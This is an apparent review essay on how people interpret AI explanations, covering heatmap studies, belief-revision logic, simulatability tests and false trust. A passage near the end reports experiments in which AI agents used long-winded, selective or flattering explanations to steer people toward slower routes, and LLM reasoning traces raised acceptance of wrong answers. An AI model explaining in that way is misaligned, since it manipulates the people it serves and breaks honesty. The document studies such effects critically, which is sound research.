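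The model has three parts. The prior, *P*(*c* | *x*), is the probability she gives, before seeing any explanation, that the system assigned label *c* to picture *x*. The likelihood, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), is how likely she would be to offer heatmap *e* herself as an explanation for that label. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, her belief after seeing the heatmap:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) *P*(*c′* | *x*),

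where the sum covers all the labels she is considering.

Suppose a recipient looks at a picture of a husky and gives a probability of 0.8 that the system called it a dog and 0.2 that it called it a wolf. To justify "dog" she would have highlighted the collar and the curled tail, and to justify "wolf" the muzzle and the grey coat. The system's heatmap covers mostly the muzzle and coat. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to her own map is 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf". If we use these similarities as the likelihoods, the calculation is:

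| Label | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| Wolf | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |

The heatmap has moved her from fairly confident to undecided. It would have moved someone who began at 0.99 for "dog" only to 0.96.

The actual model converts similarity into likelihood with an exponential curve,

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − similarity) ],

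because psychologists have found that people's willingness to generalise from one thing to another falls off in roughly this way as the two become less alike. Similarity is the overlap between the bright regions of the two maps, adjusted for their overall brightness. The number λ sets how much a mismatch counts. In the husky example, the posterior for "wolf" would be about 0.31 if λ were 1, 0.50 if it were 2.3 and 0.83 if it were 5.

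To test the model, Yang, Folke and Shafto ran two experiments with 89 pictures, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. In the first, participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, 41 of them without an explanation and 46 with a heatmap. The average guess without a heatmap served as the prior for each picture. In the second, other participants marked the regions that mattered for a given label, 65 of them for the true label and 72 for the alternative. The researchers averaged these drawings to approximate the maps that a recipient would have drawn herself. They then fitted λ, the model's only adjustable number, to the guesses of participants who had seen heatmaps.

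The model's predictions of how often people would guess correctly on each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results. Much of this correlation may come from the prior, since people who see a heatmap are still looking at the same picture. The comparison with a model that ignores the heatmap is more informative. Including the heatmap reduced the average squared error on pictures left out of the fitting by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), so the comparison of maps helps explain people's guesses. A version in which likelihood did not rise steadily with similarity did about as badly as the model that ignores the heatmap.

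This supports the theory only for groups. The priors and the drawings came from different people, so nobody checked whether how a person reads a heatmap depends on the map that person would have drawn. The model also implies that a heatmap equally unlike both of a person's maps leaves their belief unchanged, but someone who saw a heatmap highlighting an empty corner of the picture might well conclude that something had gone wrong.

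### Foreseeing errors and successes

The 2021 experiments tested explanations designed with the recipient in mind. Bayesian Teaching is a method that selects explanations by simulating what a learner would conclude from them. Suppose ResNet-50 has labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". The method tries many sets of four training pictures, two of barns and two of flagpoles. For each set, it calculates the probability that a simulated learner who had seen only those four would also say "flagpole". In symbols,

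*P*(examples | label, picture) ∝ *f*(label | picture, examples),

where *f* is the simulated learner's probability of giving the network's label. The researchers called a set helpful if that probability was above 0.8. The heatmaps followed the same principle at the level of pixels: the method hid random parts of the picture 1,000 times and gave most weight to the parts whose presence kept the network confident in its label.

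In all, 631 people took part in 15 versions of the experiment, which used different combinations of labels, examples and heatmaps. The table compares people who received no explanation with those who received the full one (helpful examples and heatmaps). It also includes the corresponding figures from the 2022 study, which used heatmaps alone.

| Study | Explanation | Errors foreseen | Successes foreseen |
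|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | None (76 people) | 32.5% | 85.3% |
| | Examples and heatmaps (66 people) | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | None (41 people) | 33% | 86% |
| | Heatmaps (46 people) | 47% | 83% |

In both studies, explanations helped people predict the network's errors but made them slightly worse at predicting its successes. In the 2021 study, people's overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. In the 2022 study, heatmaps made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 pictures.

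Part of the improvement in 2021 looks like general wariness. People who received the full explanation suspected a mistake more often when there was one (44.0% instead of 32.5%), but also when there was none (21.1% instead of 14.7%). Unwarranted suspicion grew slightly more in proportion. The 2022 figures are better in this respect, because suspicion rose much more for errors than for successes.

Wariness also improves people's accuracy in an experiment where the system is wrong two-thirds of the time. If the 2021 rates held for a system that is right 90% of the time, the explanation would lower people's overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%. It would raise their accuracy only if the system were wrong in more than about 36% of cases. The explanation could still be worthwhile if missing an error does far more harm than raising a false alarm, as it may in medicine.

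Heatmaps helped people predict the network's errors, especially with familiar categories, where people can tell that a highlighted region is an odd reason for a label. Well-chosen examples helped them predict its correct answers, apparently by teaching them what an unfamiliar category looks like. Randomly chosen examples helped less. The simulated learner's estimate of how helpful a set of examples would be also predicted people's accuracy when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. This is a serious limitation, since people most need help with errors. One likely reason is that the researchers built the learner from almost the same network as the system it was meant to explain, so it could better represent people who see a picture as the network does than people who see it differently.

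### Adding a belief and revising beliefs

Heatmap studies reduce a recipient's beliefs to probabilities for two labels. Logical accounts represent her beliefs as statements and identify which ones she must give up to accept an explanation. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, use the example of three housemates. Rain has come through a hole in the roof and wet the floor. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain in a windowless room. Tom noticed the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole. Mary therefore explains the wet floor by telling Bob that it rained and telling Tom about the hole. If she mixed up the two men and told Bob about the hole, her explanation would be true but useless to him.

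On a traditional logical account, a statement explains a fact if adding it to a set of beliefs makes the fact follow without creating a contradiction. Suppose Mary explains a wet floor to Bob by saying "it rained". The account works if Bob has no opinion about the weather. But if he already believes that the night was dry, adding "it rained" makes his beliefs contradictory. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so he could conclude that the floor is wet or that it is dry. On this account, "it rained" therefore cannot explain anything to him. In reality, he would drop his belief in a dry night and accept Mary's explanation. This process of adding a statement and removing whatever conflicts with it is called revision.

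Shvo and colleagues accordingly say that α explains β to a recipient if

[α] (*B*β ∧ ¬*B*⊥),

which means that after she revises her beliefs by α, she believes β and does not believe a contradiction. Engineers have taken up the same distinction. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, describe a framework for self-explaining technical systems that uses one symbol for an explanation that extends a user's beliefs and another for one that overwrites them.

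The definition works poorly when the recipient already knows the fact being explained. A refused applicant believes that the bank refused her, and she would still believe it after hearing that Paris is in France, so the definition counts that remark as an explanation of her refusal. Shvo and his co-authors would probably rule out the remark because they prefer explanations that contain nothing unnecessary, but in one of their examples Mary gives Bob no explanation because she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet. Most people who ask a bank for reasons know the outcome and want to know why. The definition works better if β is something the applicant does not yet believe, such as that the bank would have approved her after another year in her job.

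People who revise their beliefs may also have to choose which ones to give up. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) gives an example in which Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy, and that people with coping strategies can sleep despite their worries. Alice could make an exception for Charlie and still believe that Diana has insomnia. Or she could abandon the rule, and with it her reason for thinking that Diana sleeps badly. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure the size of a revision as the number of specific conclusions Alice gains or loses, divided by the total number she held before or after it. Making the exception changes three of the six conclusions, and abandoning the rule changes four. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her despite a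 good income faces a similar choice. She may decide that short employment is an exception, or that a good income does not guarantee approval. If she decides the latter, she may also change her mind about her brother's chances.

Most formal theories assume that people change their beliefs as little as possible. Vasileiou and Yeoh think that people look for an explanation first and then revise whatever it calls into question. They gave 62 participants everyday puzzles. In one, worried people find it hard to concentrate, but Alice was worried and did not find it hard to concentrate. In 83% of the 499 classifiable explanations, participants qualified or rejected the general rule. In the rest, they denied the specific claim, such as that Alice was worried. In a second experiment, 60 people received an explanation and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The researchers classified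 92% of 313 responses as more than minimal changes. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports the same pattern in three studies.

The percentages probably exaggerate how much people change their minds. The researchers counted any alteration of a general rule as more than minimal, which would include adding an exception for people with coping strategies. Yet in their own example about Charlie, making an exception is the minimal revision. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to the rule, which encouraged people to alter it. The results still show that people prefer qualifying a generalisation to denying a reported fact. A bank that explains one refusal should therefore expect the applicant to draw conclusions about other people's applications too.

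### Whether the belief lasts and is justified

All of these accounts predict what a recipient will believe immediately after an explanation, but real belief must also outlast the explanation. The heatmap model does not include time. It also carries nothing over from one picture to the next, because each picture has its own prior, taken from people who saw no heatmaps. The model therefore could not represent what a participant learned about the system by noticing, after twenty pictures, that the network often relied on backgrounds.

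A newer model includes memory. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied people who predicted an AI system's decisions from tables of five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. They chose subjects about which participants would know little and hid the meaning of the labels, so people had to rely on what they had learned from earlier cases. In the model, the influence of an earlier case is

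exp(−α*d*) × *t*^(−*k*),

where *d* is how much it differs from the present case, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and α and *k* set how quickly its influence falls with difference and time. If *k* is 0.5, a case from nine minutes ago has a third of the influence of an equally similar one from a minute ago. The model matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning imitations of them did.

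Recipients' beliefs affected how they read the explanations. Some participants saw how important each attribute was but not which label it favoured. One decided from earlier cases that low sulphates pointed to the first label and high sulphates to the second, and added up the importance scores accordingly. If he had remembered those cases wrongly, a correct explanation would have led him to a wrong prediction. The model describes this kind of forgetting over the course of an experiment, but nobody has shown that it applies over the months between a refusal letter and a new application.

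None of the accounts requires the resulting belief to be justified. In the heatmap model, a misleading heatmap shifts belief by the same rule as an accurate one. In the logical account of Shvo and his co-authors, Mary could explain the wet floor by telling Bob that Tom had poured water on it. Truthfulness is a further virtue in this account, but it requires only that Mary believe what she says, so an honest mistake would still count as truthful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

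Shvo and his co-authors also suggest preferring explanations that the recipient would find plausible, such as those that require the least change to her beliefs. This preference could disadvantage her when the true explanation is surprising, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

Vasileiou and Yeoh go further and make acceptance part of their rule for belief revision. Under this rule, a recipient always ends up believing the statement that the explanation was meant to support, whatever else she gives up. In their second experiment, they told participants that the explanations came from a trustworthy source so that nobody would dismiss them. They acknowledge that a person's scepticism affects which beliefs she gives up, but leave this to future work. Their current rule cannot describe an applicant who hears the bank's false reason and rightly does not believe it.

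## Testing understanding by asking recipients to predict the system

Asking a recipient what the system will do next is the most direct way to find out what she has concluded from an explanation. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs on new inputs. By this standard, an explanation is useful if it makes their predictions more accurate.

### How a simulation test works

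*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two forms of the test, adapted from a proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. A refused applicant faces a counterfactual question when she wonders whether the bank would approve her after another year in her job.

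In both forms, participants first make predictions without explanations, then read explanations, and then predict again. The score is the gain in accuracy. If a participant correctly predicts the bank's decision on 12 of 20 applications before the explanations and 15 afterwards, the gain is 15 percentage points. Some researchers instead divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them, which gives 1.25 here. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement, which gives 3/8, or 37.5%.

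The gain means little if participants can succeed in easier ways. Explanations often reveal the output they explain, so Hase and Bansal tested participants on inputs other than the ones explained. People can also learn how a system behaves from examples alone, so in the forward test participants studied the same examples without explanations before the first round. The system was wrong about half the test inputs, so a participant who gave the correct answer every time would score only about 50%. Participants had to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method could have scored well by helping with a few easy cases.

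A questionnaire is easier to run, but a recipient who says that an explanation helped her may mean that it was clear or that she liked it, or she may want to please the researchers. A prediction about a new case is harder to fake, because she has to work it out from what she believes about the system, and the researchers can check it by running the system. The test therefore checks whether the belief guides her inferences in new cases, which is one part of the definition of real belief. It rarely checks durability, because participants usually predict within minutes of reading the explanation, and in the counterfactual test they still have it in front of them. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants could not see the explanations while predicting, and some complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned.

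### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, they tested four explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. Prototype shows the most similar example from a set the model has learned. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. Composite combines all of these. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

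| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and we would expect one in twenty to reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points for LIME's effect on income predictions. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the other methods help, but it gives little reason to think they help much.

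One test item suggests why the explanations failed. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its classification after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". That word was enough for a positive classification, but participants needed to know what would happen without it. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, which did not show that changing three of them would make the classification negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

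Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's participants saw the same cases twice, always without explanations first, so they may have improved through practice. They instead assigned each participant to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new ones. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods while studying, and one group saw none. Another saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any coloured map would make people pay more attention. Nobody saw heatmaps for the test pictures.

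The heatmaps helped most in the first task, where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Over the three rounds, people correctly predicted an average of 62% of its decisions without heatmaps and 82% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The unrelated maps did not help. In the second task, the classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and the best method raised people's accuracy from 75% to 85%. In the third, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method made a significant difference.

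The researchers then compared each method's usefulness with its faithfulness according to the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. More faithful methods were not more useful. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This is weak evidence that faithfulness harms usefulness, because each task had just six methods and the deletion test has flaws. But the results do undermine choosing a method by its deletion score and assuming that people will benefit.

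Colin and his co-authors suspect that heatmaps didn't help people predict the fox classifier because they show which parts of an image affected the classification, but not what about those parts mattered. A person who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know whether the classifier used their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. If they are right, a more accurate heatmap would not help, and people would need a different kind of explanation.

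### Self-explanations and follow-up questions

A language model can put into words what it drew from the evidence, so its self-explanations might do better. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each model explained its answers both by reasoning step by step beforehand (a chain of thought) and by justifying them afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

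The test was to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up question. Language models wrote three kinds freely, and the other four kinds altered the original question in a controlled way. For example, "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?", and a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car became one about a sports car.

Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The table shows how often they were right, based on 100 questions of each kind.

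| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations "consistently improve" prediction for people as well as for models, but their figures for people do not support so strong a claim. They broke these figures down by kind of question, not by kind of explanation, so it is unclear whether people gained more from chains of thought or from post-hoc explanations.

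Two language models, one weaker and one stronger, took the same test as judges, and they gained far more:

| Judge | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

Neither kind of explanation had a clear advantage. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without help. Some of the gains may not reflect better predictions. The judges could decline to guess, and before the explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on questions with added facts, which is below chance. If refusals counted as errors, an explanation could have raised the score by making the judge answer more often.

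The model judges were also poor substitutes for people. A judge's prediction matched a person's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants' written reasons help explain the small gains. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. One participant read that some American pupils qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations did not help when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. They sometimes made predictions worse. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, took it as a sign of what GPT-4 would say about police officers, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

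### Guessing the right answer

A participant may predict a system's output by solving the task herself. For example, anyone who sees a wolf in a picture can guess a good classifier's label. Researchers balance the test between the system's successes and errors to try to prevent this. The balancing works reasonably well against people who project their own judgement onto the system, because they miss its errors, but it works less well when the participant is another language model.

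In Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half the test items. On several datasets, they were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. A model that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%, so to reach 70% it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

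0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The models apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier even without an explanation, so the content of an explanation made little difference. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", and another with "dentistry" and "teeth". The first explanation was plainly worse, yet the average score was 71.2% with either method.

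Researchers can hide the names of the categories, so the predicting model has to choose between "class 1" and "class 2". But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues built an explanation that did only this, for example by associating class 1 with the word "surgeon", and it beat every real method. They recommend including more of the system's errors in the test and checking that a method does better than an explanation that only reveals the names.

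Even when an explanation greatly improves predictions of a system, the improvement may come from what it reveals about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Chains of thought raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and post-hoc explanations by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word added almost nothing. The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another's answers. Llama-3's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage rather than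 about Llama-3.

Researchers still use models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), from November, approximates how useful an explanation is to people by using a model with the same architecture as the one being explained. This model can show whether an explanation contains usable information, but its results are poor evidence that a person would use that information, because Hong and Roth's judges rarely agreed with people.

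### Felt understanding

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident without predicting much better. Psychologists call a similar effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand things like zips and bicycles, and become much less confident when asked to explain in detail how they work. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding of it.

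*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) reports that explanations of AI systems can create the same illusion in people without technical training. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants in the experiments by Chromik and his co-authors felt that they understood the model after reading such explanations, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. The explanations were feature attributions for individual decisions, and participants drew conclusions from them about how the model worked in general.

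People also misread explanations of a model as a whole. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so any mistake was the reader's. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model overall. The chart did not show whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct response to a claim that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase it was "cannot infer". Many participants answered "true" or "false" instead.

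When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with a diagram of how the prediction changed with two factors, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual explanation and 50% with the model's own structure. When the explanation did not settle it, participants did best with the counterfactual explanation, but answered correctly only 39% of the time. People who misread the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

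Xuan and her co-authors conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The comparison with counterfactual explanations supports this. But participants found the model's structure hard to understand, and in the main analysis they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy explanations. The safer conclusion is that finding an explanation easy does not protect people from misreading it.

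Similar results come from research on agents that learn by trial and error. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and had to identify which of the four goals it had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand.

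| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the description of the next move almost as helpful as the video, although it barely improved their predictions over guessing. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right 20.8% of the time. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video. Predicting an agent's goal differs from predicting its next output, and the study had no group without explanations, but participants' ratings clearly did not match their accuracy.

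These ratings asked about understanding, ease or confidence. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) instead presents a questionnaire about how well people think they can predict a system, with items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The researchers tried it on 200 people who had studied 20 decisions of a program that judges restaurant reviews by adding up a score for each word. The program made systematic mistakes, such as reading "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants saw heatmaps or bar charts of the word scores. For others, the researchers added random noise to the scores.

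The type of explanation affected how predictable people found the program but not how accurately they predicted it. Noise made their predictions less accurate but did not make the program feel less predictable, even though the examples included repeated sentences to help people notice inconsistency. The correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was 0.05, practically zero. A more flexible analysis that accounted for trust and other ratings found that people who felt more able to predict the program were somewhat more accurate, while those who trusted it more were less accurate. Felt predictability may therefore carry some information about how well people can predict a program, but not enough to replace testing them.

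Hase and Bansal had reached a similar result by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Participants gave Composite some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them predict the system. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The true relationship may be weakly positive, but researchers could not have told from the ratings alone which explanations worked.

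### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

People can also predict a system by rote. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, only the agent whose goal was to lose lives had negative expected rewards, so participants could identify it by a minus sign. Participants shown the reward summaries recognised this goal about half the time, and the other three goals about as often as they would have by guessing. Many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that GPT-4 would answer a slightly altered question as it had answered the original. A rule like this may be a real belief, since it guides predictions in new cases, but it is about a narrow regularity. Researchers can detect reliance on such a rule only with test cases where the regularity doesn't hold, so what a good score means depends largely on which cases they choose.

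Conversely, a recipient may understand a reason and still be unable to predict the system's decisions. If the bank tells an applicant that short employment counted against her, she can infer that it would probably also refuse an otherwise identical applicant who started work last month, but not what it would decide about someone with ten years in the job and half the income. If the researchers make her guess, she will often be wrong, even though she fully understood the explanation. If a system decides partly at random, even someone who knew its whole mechanism could not predict every output.

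One remedy is to let the recipient say that she cannot tell what the system will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) represents what a person expects after reading explanation *e* as a function *h*, where *h*(*x′*) is either the output she predicts for a new input *x′* or the symbol ⊥, meaning that she cannot infer one. Researchers can then measure the explanation's precision, which is the share of her predictions, excluding ⊥, that match the system's outputs, and its generality, which is how widely it applies beyond the original input. If an applicant correctly predicts the outputs for people who differ from her only in length of employment and answers ⊥ for everyone else, the explanation has high precision and low generality.

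Both measures are necessary, because precision alone would favour an explanation that supported only one safe prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore required a prediction every time. But their rule also penalises people who recognise the limits of what they have learned, which most of Xuan and colleagues' participants did not. A fairer question for a recipient who knows only one of the system's reasons would be which of two applications that differ only in length of employment gets the higher score. She can answer that without knowing the bank's threshold for approval.

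## How explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers

A person may believe a system's output even if she cannot predict what the system will do. A loan officer who reads three sentences of reasons for a refusal may become more confident that the applicant would not have repaid, without learning anything about how the model would treat the next applicant. Psychologists found decades ago that explaining a claim tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is true.

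In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments and concluded that explaining or imagining a possibility makes people more confident that it is true. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) describe a 1980 example in which people who had to explain why risk-takers would make better firefighters then believed the connection was stronger than people who had not explained it. Koehler suggested that a person who explains a claim temporarily assumes it is true and checks how well it fits the evidence. In his account, this changes how she frames the problem, weighs the evidence and looks for more, and she neglects the alternatives. A loan officer who has to write a refusal letter himself may therefore become more confident that the refusal is right.

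Tešić and Hahn tested how reading an explanation affects people's confidence in a claim. They showed 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Half of the people also read an explanation, for instance that the uninfected stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them. Yet the Black Death explanation only describes what quarantine involved and contains no evidence that it ended the plague.

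In a larger experiment with 959 people, the claims came from either experts, such as a senior researcher, or laypeople, such as a high-school student. An explanation raised confidence from 49.0% to 60.3% when the speaker was a layperson, but only from 64.8% to 70.0% when the speaker was an expert. People also thought speakers were more reliable if they gave an explanation. This is partly reasonable, because people who can supply details often know more. But details are a much weaker sign of knowledge in language models, which can supply them for almost any answer.

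### Reasons that carry no information

In 1978, in the best-known experiment on empty reasons, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Psychologists call such reasons placebic. When she asked to copy twenty pages, 24% agreed if she gave the placebic reason, the same as with no reason, and 42% if she gave the real one. People apparently considered the reason more carefully when the favour was larger.

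In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the same idea to a program that recommended meals. Their 30 participants reported similar trust in it whether its explanations were real or placebic, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust, while Langer measured compliance, and people can let a stranger use a photocopier without coming to believe anything.

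Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether nearly empty explanations could lead people to act against their own interests. Fifty people looked at maps showing several routes and how long each would take, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. The researchers based the agents' explanations on findings about what people like in an explanation:

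- One agent wrote at length, and truthfully, about matters such as topography and the timing of traffic lights, without adding any information about the route.
- Another compared its route only with even slower ones.
- A third discussed general formulas for travel time.
- A fourth flattered the driver's "discerning taste".

The long-winded agent and the selective one each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 18% for the flatterer and 15% for the one that used formulas. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% chose the long-winded one and 38% the selective one. An agent that recommended a bad route without an explanation, above a table ranking the routes by speed, persuaded people only 10.7% of the time. That comparison overstates the explanations' effect, because the table also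 made it easier to see that the recommended route was slow.

Participants may also have had a sensible reason to switch. The maps didn't show driving conditions, so a participant could suppose that an agent that mentioned traffic lights had information she lacked. Participants also received a flat £5 and never had to make the journey, so a poor choice had no consequences for them.

### False trust in language models' answers

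Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants a financial reason to be right. They also measured how often people's confidence in an answer was misplaced. Their measure, false trust, is the share of the answers a person judges correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct.

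If a group judges 80 answers correct and 36 of them are wrong, its false trust is 36/80, or 45%.

In the study, published in May 2026, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

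The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the fifth read a two-sided explanation, which argued for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct | False trust | Accuracy of judgments |
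|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' data, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although the researchers write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. The traces and one-sided explanations did increase the share of all answers that people judged correct, from 57.3% with the answer alone to 64.5% with traces and 66.0% with one-sided explanations.

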